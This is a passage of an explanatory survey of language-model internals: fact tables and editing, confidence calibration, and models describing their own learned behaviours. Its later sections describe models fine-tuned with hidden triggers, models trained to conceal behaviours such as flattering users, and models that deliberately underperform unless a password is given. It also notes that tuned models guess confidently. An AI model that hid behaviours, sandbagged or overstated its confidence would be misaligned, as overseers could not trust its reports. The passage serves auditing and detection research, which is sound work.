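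The collapse may also have occurred because the table helps the network recognise names, while later layers supply the facts about the people named. Ordinary models need several layers to work out whom a name refers to. In an example that Cheng and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, the hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" stands for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana herself in the sixth. Engram appears to speed this up, since hidden states at its layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. Removing the table would ruin factual answers under either explanation.

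This would also explain why the table helps with more than facts. The model with Engram scored 1.9 points higher than the model of equal size on TriviaQA, but 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Both models were mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks and uses only a few of them per token. Cheng and colleagues moved varying shares of the unused experts' parameters to the table. Prediction was best when the table had 20% to 25% of these parameters, and worse when it had more.

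In the deployed model, the dependence on the table is concentrated on obscure subjects. Chen and colleagues set every row of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero and ran four knowledge tests:

| Test | With tables (%) | Without tables (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, questions about subjects of varying popularity | 52.4 | 15.6 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 |
| NQ-open, factual questions | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| CMMLU, Chinese exam questions | 89.5 | 81.4 |

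On PopQA, the question set Mallen and colleagues used to study obscure facts, the model lost about 70% of its accuracy, and its wrong answers were still well formed. On TriviaQA, it kept 83% of its accuracy, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so this larger network can evidently recall many well-known facts another way. Compressing the tables to one bit produced a milder version of the same pattern, lowering accuracy by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA and 1.5 points on the most popular. Chen and colleagues did not include reading comprehension in this test, so the evidence for its contrast with factual recall comes only from the original, smaller model.

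Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table but depends on it less, losing 12.9 of its 39.6 points on PopQA. According to Clubic's *DeepSeek dévoile un nouveau modèle IA puissant et économe*, Alibaba plans to build its Qwen 4 models on the same architecture.

### Changing a fact that has many addresses

If facts about a name depend on known rows, an engineer might update a fact by changing those rows and leaving the rest of the network alone. But each row belongs to a sequence of words rather than to a fact. Suppose Alex moves from Lab M to Lab N. "The employer of Alex" uses the row for "of Alex", but "Where does Alex work?" uses the row for "does Alex", so correcting the "of Alex" row doesn't change the row used by the second question. "The mother of Alex" also uses the row for "of Alex", so the correction may wrongly change the answer about Alex's mother.

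Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *EngramEdit*. They first have the model write several wordings of the question, with different words just before the subject's name. Keeping all the weights fixed, they then search for a single vector to add to the table's output at the end of the name, so that the model gives the new answer to every wording. They limit the vector's length to keep the change small.

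The remaining task is to divide this change among the rows. Let *A* be a matrix with one line per wording and one column per word sequence, containing 1 where the wording uses the sequence and 0 elsewhere. Let *B* list the desired change for each wording, and let *u*ⱼ be the change to sequence *j*'s vector. EngramEdit finds the changes *U* that minimise

‖*AU* − *B*‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖*u*ⱼ‖²,

which has the exact solution *U* = (*AᵀA* + Λ)⁻¹*AᵀB*, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties λⱼ. The penalty is larger for sequences that are short or common, since more unrelated questions use them.

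In an example with invented figures, a single wording uses "of Alex" with a penalty of 0.4 and "employer of Alex" with a penalty of 0.1. The solution puts 19% of the desired change into "of Alex" and 74% into "employer of Alex". A question about Alex's mother then receives 19% of a change meant for his employer. With both penalties at 0.1, it would receive 48%. When many edits share a sequence, the same calculation finds one compromise for all of them. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately instead, success on the edited prompts in ZsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4%.

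They tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that adds its table vectors together without DeepSeek's gate. After 2,000 edits to facts in CounterFact, the results were as follows:

| Method | Edited prompts (%) | New wordings (%) | Unrelated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning the rows used at the subject's name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
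| MoEEdit, which edits the experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |

EngramEdit and fine-tuning the same kind of rows both succeed on the original prompt and leave unrelated answers mostly unchanged. EngramEdit works on many more rewordings of the prompt because it changes more of the addresses that a question might look up. ALOE's gates, by contrast, seldom opened for rewordings.

The edits also helped when the model had to reason from a changed fact, as in a question about the city where Alex's employer is based. EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered such questions directly, but its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Cai and colleagues explain that an intermediate step can activate the edited rows. For instance, if the model writes a sentence about where Alex works, that sentence may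 supply the address that the question lacked.

The edits had modest side effects. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability, with the largest drop on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an edited vector, so most of these errors are traceable. An engineer can also withdraw an edit. Switching off the changes related to a fact mostly removed the new answer, while switching off the same number of other changes had no effect.

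As with ROME, the success of an edit does not show that the original fact was in those rows.

### Shared rows and unreadable values

A new wording can still miss every edited row. This happened with only about 2% of the unseen rewordings in Cai and colleagues' tests, but those accounted for half of the failures on rewordings. A nickname, a translation or a phrase such as "her employer" could also miss every edited row, because the address depends on the words just before each token, which may not include the name.

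DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's vocabulary allows 9.8 billion two-token sequences, but each table has only about 16 million rows, so about 600 possible sequences share each row, though most of them never occur in real text. The eight hash functions help because two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.

Collisions seem to do little harm to text prediction. In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Tao Lin (2026) gave the 100,000 most frequent sequences of each length their own rows in a small model, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The average prediction error was 4.480 with these rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Lin suggests that collisions may even help by discouraging the model from memorising its training text. Shared rows are still a problem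 for someone auditing a single fact, because changing a row may also affect phrases that nobody has listed.

The gate does not reliably show where the table helps. In Tao Lin's model, it came to favour frequent sequences early in training and kept doing so after the model had become better at predicting the rare ones. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where rare names receive the larger gates. Tao Lin's model had trained on only about 82 million tokens, which may explain the difference. Training adjusts the gate in both models to improve text prediction, so a high value means the network is using the row, even if the row is wrong.

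The rows themselves are unreadable. Chen and colleagues found that the numbers in DeepSeek's rows are distributed almost like random draws from a bell curve. An engineer can compute which rows "Pianoplayers" selects, but she will not find Burgess's name or a source in them. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless class Engram as explicit memory in *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), because they call any separate store with its own means of access explicit. Engram's table is addressable but still implicit under Gao and colleagues' stricter definition.

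## Whether a model knows what it knows

An engineer who cannot read a model's stored facts might still learn when to trust the model if it produces a number that is high when its answers are right and low when they are wrong. Such a number would express a reliability condition, and language models probably already have one. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards probabilities that match how often it is right, and researchers have found internal features that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. Changing those features can make a model decline a question or invent an answer.

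### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test works for a model. Let *Q*_c be the set of questions the model answers with confidence *c*. The model is calibrated if its reliability on that set, *r*(*Q*_c), equals *c* for every *c*.

Few questions in a test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bands. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each band:

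ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of questions in band *m* and *N* is the total. Here is an invented test of 100 questions:

| Confidence band | Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

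The model is overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12. Its answers in the top confidence band are wrong one time in five, while its confidence implies one in twenty.

A low ECE does not by itself make confidence useful. The same model gets 69 of the 100 questions right, so if it reported 69% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 31 errors. The AUC, which Li and colleagues used for ALOE's addresses, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model would score 0.214 if it always reported 69%, and 0, the best possible score, if it reported 100% for its right answers and 0% for its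 wrong ones.

### Where the confidence comes from

The measure of a model's confidence that takes the least computation is the probability it already computes for each possible next token. If it gives "B" a probability of 0.8 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.8. Open questions are harder, because the model can word one answer in many ways. Asked who the prime minister is, it might give 0.4 to "Y", 0.3 to "It is Y" and 0.2 to "The prime minister is Y". No single wording gets more than 0.4, although the three together give 0.9 to the same name.

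Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings. A program asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ, and then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p*(*g*) is the share of answers in group *g*,

semantic entropy = −Σ_g *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*).

Suppose that seven answers out of ten name Y, two name Z and one names W. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten named Y, even in different words, and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if they gave ten different names. Low entropy shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right, since an out-of-date model may well give the outdated answer Y all ten times.

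A third option is to train a predictor. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in two ways in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), the model reads several of its own sampled answers and then judges whether one of them is true. P(IK), short for "I know", predicts whether the model can answer the question at all. An engineer can train a P(IK) predictor by sampling, say, 30 answers to each practice question and marking them. If 12 are right, the target for that question is 0.4.

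Kadavath and colleagues reported that P(IK) changed when the prompt included relevant source material or hints towards the solution of a maths problem, so it depended on more than the subject of the question. P(IK) is the closest of these scores to a reliability condition as defined at the start, because averaging it over a class of questions estimates *r*(*Q*) before anyone knows the answers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the predictor is calibrated on that class. A low score doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, since a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it.

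### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, though less so when one option was "none of the above".

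*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect good calibration in a base model, one trained only to predict text. If a model gives too much probability to the responses it favours, multiplying those probabilities by a factor slightly below 1 and rescaling the rest would lower its average prediction error. Training adjusts the weights to lower that error, so a sufficiently flexible model shouldn't stay miscalibrated in this way. In the proof, the amount of miscalibration equals the slope of the error with respect to the scaling factor, and that slope is zero at a minimum. The proof covers only one probability threshold, so it doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

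Kalai and colleagues show that even a calibrated base model has to make some errors, because certain facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the theory from tokens to meanings. It predicts that a base model will be calibrated over whole answers, whatever their wording, if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory doesn't guarantee this calibration after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. It also doesn't guarantee it when a model reasons at length before answering, presumably because the model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

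Nearly everyone uses models that have had this further training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured its effect on six models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each base model, then its instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, then the tuned version in the usual chat format. The ECE rose at each step:

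| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Accuracy also rose at each step, so the tuned models got more questions right but were worse at indicating which ones they would get wrong. That ability declined less in the larger model of each family. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, so these figures are a weak guide to the biggest commercial systems of 2026. Some evidence suggests that size doesn't fully prevent the decline. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

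Asking the tuned models to state their confidence didn't solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". They propose pasting the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This takes little effort and reduced overconfidence, but the need for it is worrying, because who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that training on human preferences can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

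### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that states its confidence badly may still have a better signal inside. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Then they scored each feature by its activity at the last token of the name:

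*s* = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it).

A feature that is active on 85% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.80. Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories. This ruled out features that worked only for films, for example. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

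In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-name feature responds to LeBron James and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, which is also where Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name feature to the hidden state made the model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from all the weights that could write it made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show what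 the features can do when added at high strength. Random features added at the same strength provide a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, chat training seems to have reused a signal that was already there.

The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature, these heads gave less weight even to known names.

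Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, suggest how such features produce a refusal. The chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" group so that the model answers. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it can find no record of him, but when the question is about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

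When researchers strengthened the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened related features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word that suggested doubt. But the circuit is probably only part of the explanation, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were far stronger than the features' normal activity.

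It does plausibly explain some of the answers that models confidently invent. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. The model had recognised Karpathy correctly, but recognising a person doesn't guarantee knowing what he has written. Recognition switched off the refusal anyway, and the model produced the most plausible title it could.

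A familiar name is thus a coarse sign of reliability. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a finer one by comparing questions that a chat model answered correctly with questions it got wrong, leaving out those it declined. They found a feature, active before the answer begins, that also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.732. This is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the feature was more active for the right one over a quarter of the time. The models' replies did not reflect such signals well. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an unknown entity, Gemma favoured "yes".

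### When an answer is worth giving

Even a well-calibrated model needs a rule for when to answer. Kalai and colleagues derive one from the way a test is marked. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some *t* between 0 and 1. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

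points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At a confidence of 0.6, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should say it doesn't know. At 0.9, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

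Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, which is the same as setting *t* to zero. The expected score for an answer is then *p*, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, and the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. The first model scores 70 with or without a penalty, while the second scores 73 without one and −8 if each wrong answer loses 3 points.

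Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the systems that score a model's outputs during training can also favour confident answers over accurate ones. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have exposed the guess, since their semantic entropy is as high as three answers allow.

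Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the value of *t* in the instructions. A model that chose well whether to answer at every threshold would reveal a reliability condition through its behaviour, because the questions it answered at *t* = 0.9 would be the ones it was more than 90% likely to get right. They call this behavioural calibration.

The same scoring can train a model to state an honest number. Multiply the points by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Let the model state a confidence *p*, and count its answer only at thresholds below *p*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then earns *p* − *p*²/2 and a wrong one earns −*p*²/2. Doubling both gives

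reward = *v* − (*p* − *v*)²,

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and it combines a point for being right with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is *c*, its expected reward is 2*cp* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *c*. A model with a 0.6 chance expects 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.27 if it claims 0.9.

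In practice, this kind of training works only if the model produces a range of confidence levels. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models initially state confidence levels within a narrow range, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model on confidence levels derived from its own sampled attempts before reinforcement learning. This method improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks.

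*CALIBER* (2026) trains two estimates, one before the model reasons about a problem and one after. A user deciding whether to consult the model needs the first, because it concerns the question itself, while the second concerns a particular attempt at it. The first is also harder to train. When its training signal was weak, the estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered, so *CALIBER* splits the training into two stages. Results like these suggest that developers can undo much of the damage from post-training if they measure it.

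### How much a model knows about a topic

A model's confidence in one item on a list doesn't show whether the list is complete, since every item may be right while others are missing. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the diaries of invented people to study whether models know when a list is complete.

Each diarist had between one and eight numbered entries, made of short lines such as "Time: Morning". The researchers fine-tuned small language models on each entry as a separate document. They also trained the models on examples of the task, which was to recall all of a person's entries in order. For the diarists in the test, the training data included the entries but never the complete list, and the question didn't give the number of entries. An answer counted as right only if it contained every entry, without errors or additions.

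Models that were too small, or that had trained on too few diarists, tended to recall a random number of entries, with some leaving entries out and others inventing extra ones. Models that were large enough and had trained on enough diarists recalled the right number. A version of the OPT model with 125 million parameters, trained on 32,000 diarists, got 92% of the answers completely right. The smallest Pythia and Flan-T5 models got 22% and 13% on the same data, and Flan-T5 began to improve only at a much larger size. Diarists with eight entries were no harder than those with one. All the models did better when each person's entries formed a single training document, so the difficulty was in collecting facts scattered across the training text.

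Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a topic, but the models may only have learned when to stop. In a further test, the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer. When it started with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth. When it gave the last entry and then the first, they continued with the second and third but later skipped some entries, including the last. This looks more like searching for the next entry than consulting a total in advance, though either would help someone who needs a complete list.

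It is unclear how far the result carries over to ordinary knowledge. The diary entries were numbered, unlike facts about a real country or person. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters and were trained on the diaries so many times that they overfitted to the task. Prato and colleagues say a proper test would mix the documents into the original training text of a much larger model.

### What one number leaves out

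A single confidence score can express how likely an answer is to be right, but not why it is uncertain. A model might assign 0.5 to its answer about someone's birthday because its training data contained too little about that person, or to its prediction of a coin toss because nobody could know the outcome in advance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes the first as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric, and argues that current models have no mechanism for estimating them separately. The difference matters because looking something up can answer the birthday question but can't predict the coin toss.

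The confidence score also doesn't include the circumstances in which the answer would become false. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 2025 on questions about heads of government, so it is right on 95% of those it answers with 95% confidence. If a fifth of the countries in those questions change leaders within a year, the model will be right on only about 76% of the same questions, but its confidence will still be 95%.

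Ferrando and colleagues' features can help detect names that are too new to be in a model's training data. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features were less active. A change of prime minister is harder to detect with these features, because a question about who leads a country contains only the country's name, which was in the training data.

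## Models that describe their own conditional behaviour

Unlike a confidence score, a sentence can state the circumstances in which an answer holds. Some researchers therefore train models to describe in words what they have learned to do and when they do it. Researchers can best test these descriptions on behaviours they implanted themselves by fine-tuning, because they know the true condition and can check the model's description against it. Nobody could check a model's description of when it uses the name of country X's prime minister, because nobody has a full list of the inputs that produce the name.

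Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a harmless example by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 500 requests with answers. In 150 of these, the request started with a rare marker and the answer was in French. The other 350 had no marker and an English answer. The model now answers in French when a request starts with the marker and otherwise behaves like any English-speaking assistant. A complete self-report would name both the effect and the trigger, as in "I answer in French when the request starts with this marker".

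The trigger is an access condition, and a user who has never heard of the marker is very unlikely to find it by trying inputs. Even if the model reported the trigger perfectly, the user would not learn a validity condition from that report, such as the dates of Y's term in office.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Fine-tuned models can describe an implanted behaviour without help, but not reliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them do it on request. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour. One version brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, and another adds mistakes only when a user asks it to fix spelling.

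In each version the behaviour is in a small adapter, Δᵢ, attached to the base model *M*. The researchers then trained one more adapter, *A*, to work with all the versions. If *q* is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and *b*ᵢ is the correct description of behaviour *i*, the training minimises

average over *i* and *q* of −log *p*(*b*ᵢ | *q*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*).

Shenoy and colleagues call *A* an introspection adapter. *A* is the same for every version and the questions are general, so the model must rely mostly on Δᵢ to choose a description. They removed explicit mentions of some behaviours from the fine-tuning data so that a model could not repeat a description it had read.

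An adapter trained this way often describes behaviours that the model doesn't have. To reduce this, the researchers reserved 10% of the behaviours for a second stage. They had the adapter describe the models with those behaviours, and another language model scored each description from 1 to 10. They paired descriptions so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Preference training on these pairs made the better description more probable relative to the worse one.

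The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly promoting one country's interests. The models had learned these behaviours from example conversations or synthetic documents, and had then been trained not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

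Larger models in the Qwen3 family gave better reports, with the share of correct descriptions rising from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. But these figures are for new behaviours of familiar kinds. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model reached only about 10%, and training on more than five kinds of behaviour didn't raise that. *WaXup* (2026) proposes averaging the weight changes of existing fine-tuned models, which takes little compute, to produce more models to train adapters on.

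### The effect without the trigger

On one family of models unlike those it was trained on, the adapter identified the effect of the fine-tuning but not the input condition that triggers it. The condition is more important to someone who wants to know when a model will use what it has learned.

The scores above don't show how often this happens, because the grading mostly ignores conditions. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model withholds information when users might harm animals. A report that the model brings up animal welfare in every conversation counts as correct, although it gets both the action and the condition wrong.

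When the adapter does state a condition, that condition may come from the adapter's own training. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models that deliberately perform below their ability, taken from an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute. With the adapter attached, these models claimed some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, about twice the 15.8% for comparable models without this behaviour. They typically claimed to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The adapter had been trained on models with exactly that condition, but these two models behaved differently. The adapter may have detected something real about them and described it in terms familiar from its training, although the researchers caution that it could also have reacted to some unrelated similarity.

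### A reporter built for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that adds French phrases to English replies when the prompt contains a French cue, and 0.00 for the model that switches to French at the marker. For the marker model and one other, at least 99% of the answers confidently described behaviours that the models didn't have.

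Even the perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter works. It scored 1.00 on two behaviours, but Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed its training split and found that both appeared to be in it, though they couldn't confirm this. When they implanted the French-phrases behaviour again with different LoRA settings, the hit rate fell to 0.10.

Their alternative, called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. It first runs up to 500 fine-tuning prompts and an equal number of ordinary ones through the model, and records the hidden state *h* at the last token of each prompt. The behaviour direction at a layer is the difference between the two averages:

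*v* = average *h* on fine-tuning prompts − average *h* on ordinary prompts.

A second direction, *s*, separates describing a style from adopting it. Kutsyk and Zieliński computed *s* from 168 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair have the same content, but one mentions a language, format or persona in plain English and the other adopts it. The languages did not include French.

The adapter then learns to continue answers to general questions about the model, none of which mentions the behaviour. Its loss has three parts:

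loss = *L*_text + *L*_behaviour + 10 *L*_stable,

*L*_behaviour = average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(*h*, *v*)),

*L*_stable = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(*h*, *s*)).

*L*_text is the ordinary next-token error, which keeps the model answering in readable English instead of refusing. *L*_behaviour keeps the learned behaviour active while the model answers. If the cosine similarity between *h* and *v* is 0.05, this term is 0.15, and it reaches zero once the similarity is 0.2. On its own, *L*_behaviour can make the model speak French when it should report that it speaks French. *L*_stable prevents this by penalising hidden states whose similarity to *s* falls below a threshold τ.

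SAR's hit rate was above 0.10 for all seven behaviours and averaged 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. SAR described invented behaviours in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the adapter. This is a clear improvement, but the hit rate is a generous measure because only one of five answers has to be right. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour would still have to work out which answers to believe.

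SAR doesn't recover the trigger either, a limitation that Kutsyk and Zieliński call "behavior, not rule". Reports that described the behaviour correctly often included invented triggers, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. An auditor could do better in this example without the model's help, because SAR requires the fine-tuning data, and sorting those data by language would reveal the same marker in front of all 150 French answers.

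The method is more useful when a behaviour spreads beyond its training examples. The researchers trained one model only to answer trivia questions falsely, for instance by naming Paris as the capital of Latvia. Under some system prompts, it also gave false answers to other kinds of question. With SAR attached, it reported, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." This is a crude reliability condition, though it doesn't identify the questions. An AI judge classed 420 of this model's 500 reports as general descriptions. Human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general across the models they checked.

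### Naming the trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to name the trigger itself. They assume that the auditor already knows the effect, which is what SAR tries to discover. Their measure, AWARENESS@*k*, compares guesses with the true trigger *s*. For each of a set of prompts that don't contain the trigger, the model makes *k* guesses, and the best one, *s*′, counts:

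AWARENESS@*k* = average over prompts of |*s*′ ∩ *s*| / |*s*′ ∪ *s*|.

The fraction is the same overlap measure that SCAN applies to sets of features. If the trigger is "current year 2024" and the best guess is "year 2024", two of the three distinct words appear in both, so the score is 0.67.

Models tested immediately after fine-tuning scored 0. They responded to the trigger but could not name it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the reversal curse, the same one-way recall that limited ROME's edits. Training a model to produce French after the marker doesn't teach it to produce the marker when someone asks what leads to French. When reversed examples were added, in which the model reads an answer and has to produce the prompt, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters reached at most 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt. The same method had worked on some larger models in earlier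 research.

Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and a program adds it to ten prompts and measures the share *e* on which a frozen copy of the model shows the known effect. The reward is

(*e* + *e*ℓ)/2,

where ℓ is 1 for a trigger of one token and falls by 0.025 for each further token, up to 20. A one-token guess that works on nine of the ten prompts earns 0.9, and a nine-token guess that works equally well earns 0.81. The program never uses the true trigger. After this training, the five models in the study scored between 0.54 and 1.00 with only five guesses per prompt. In four of the five, the reward rose abruptly from near zero.

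The researchers describe this as self-awareness, but the training rewards any guess that works, so a model with no knowledge of itself could in principle find the trigger by trial and error. The fifth model, built for writing code, found many phrases that produced the effect even though nobody had implanted them.

Blind search can't be the whole explanation, though. One trigger was a sequence of four meaningless two-letter fragments, designed to work only when complete and in the right order. A model would almost never produce that sequence by chance, and it should have received little or no reward for getting three fragments right. It must have drawn on traces of the trigger in its weights, which the reversed examples had probably strengthened. Most likely, the weights made certain guesses more probable and the reward selected those that worked.

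An auditor can test a trigger the model proposes, so the distinction matters less to her than it might seem. If the marker produces French on ten prompts out of ten, it is an access condition, however the model came up with it. Finding one trigger that works doesn't rule out others.

### Reading the model or guessing

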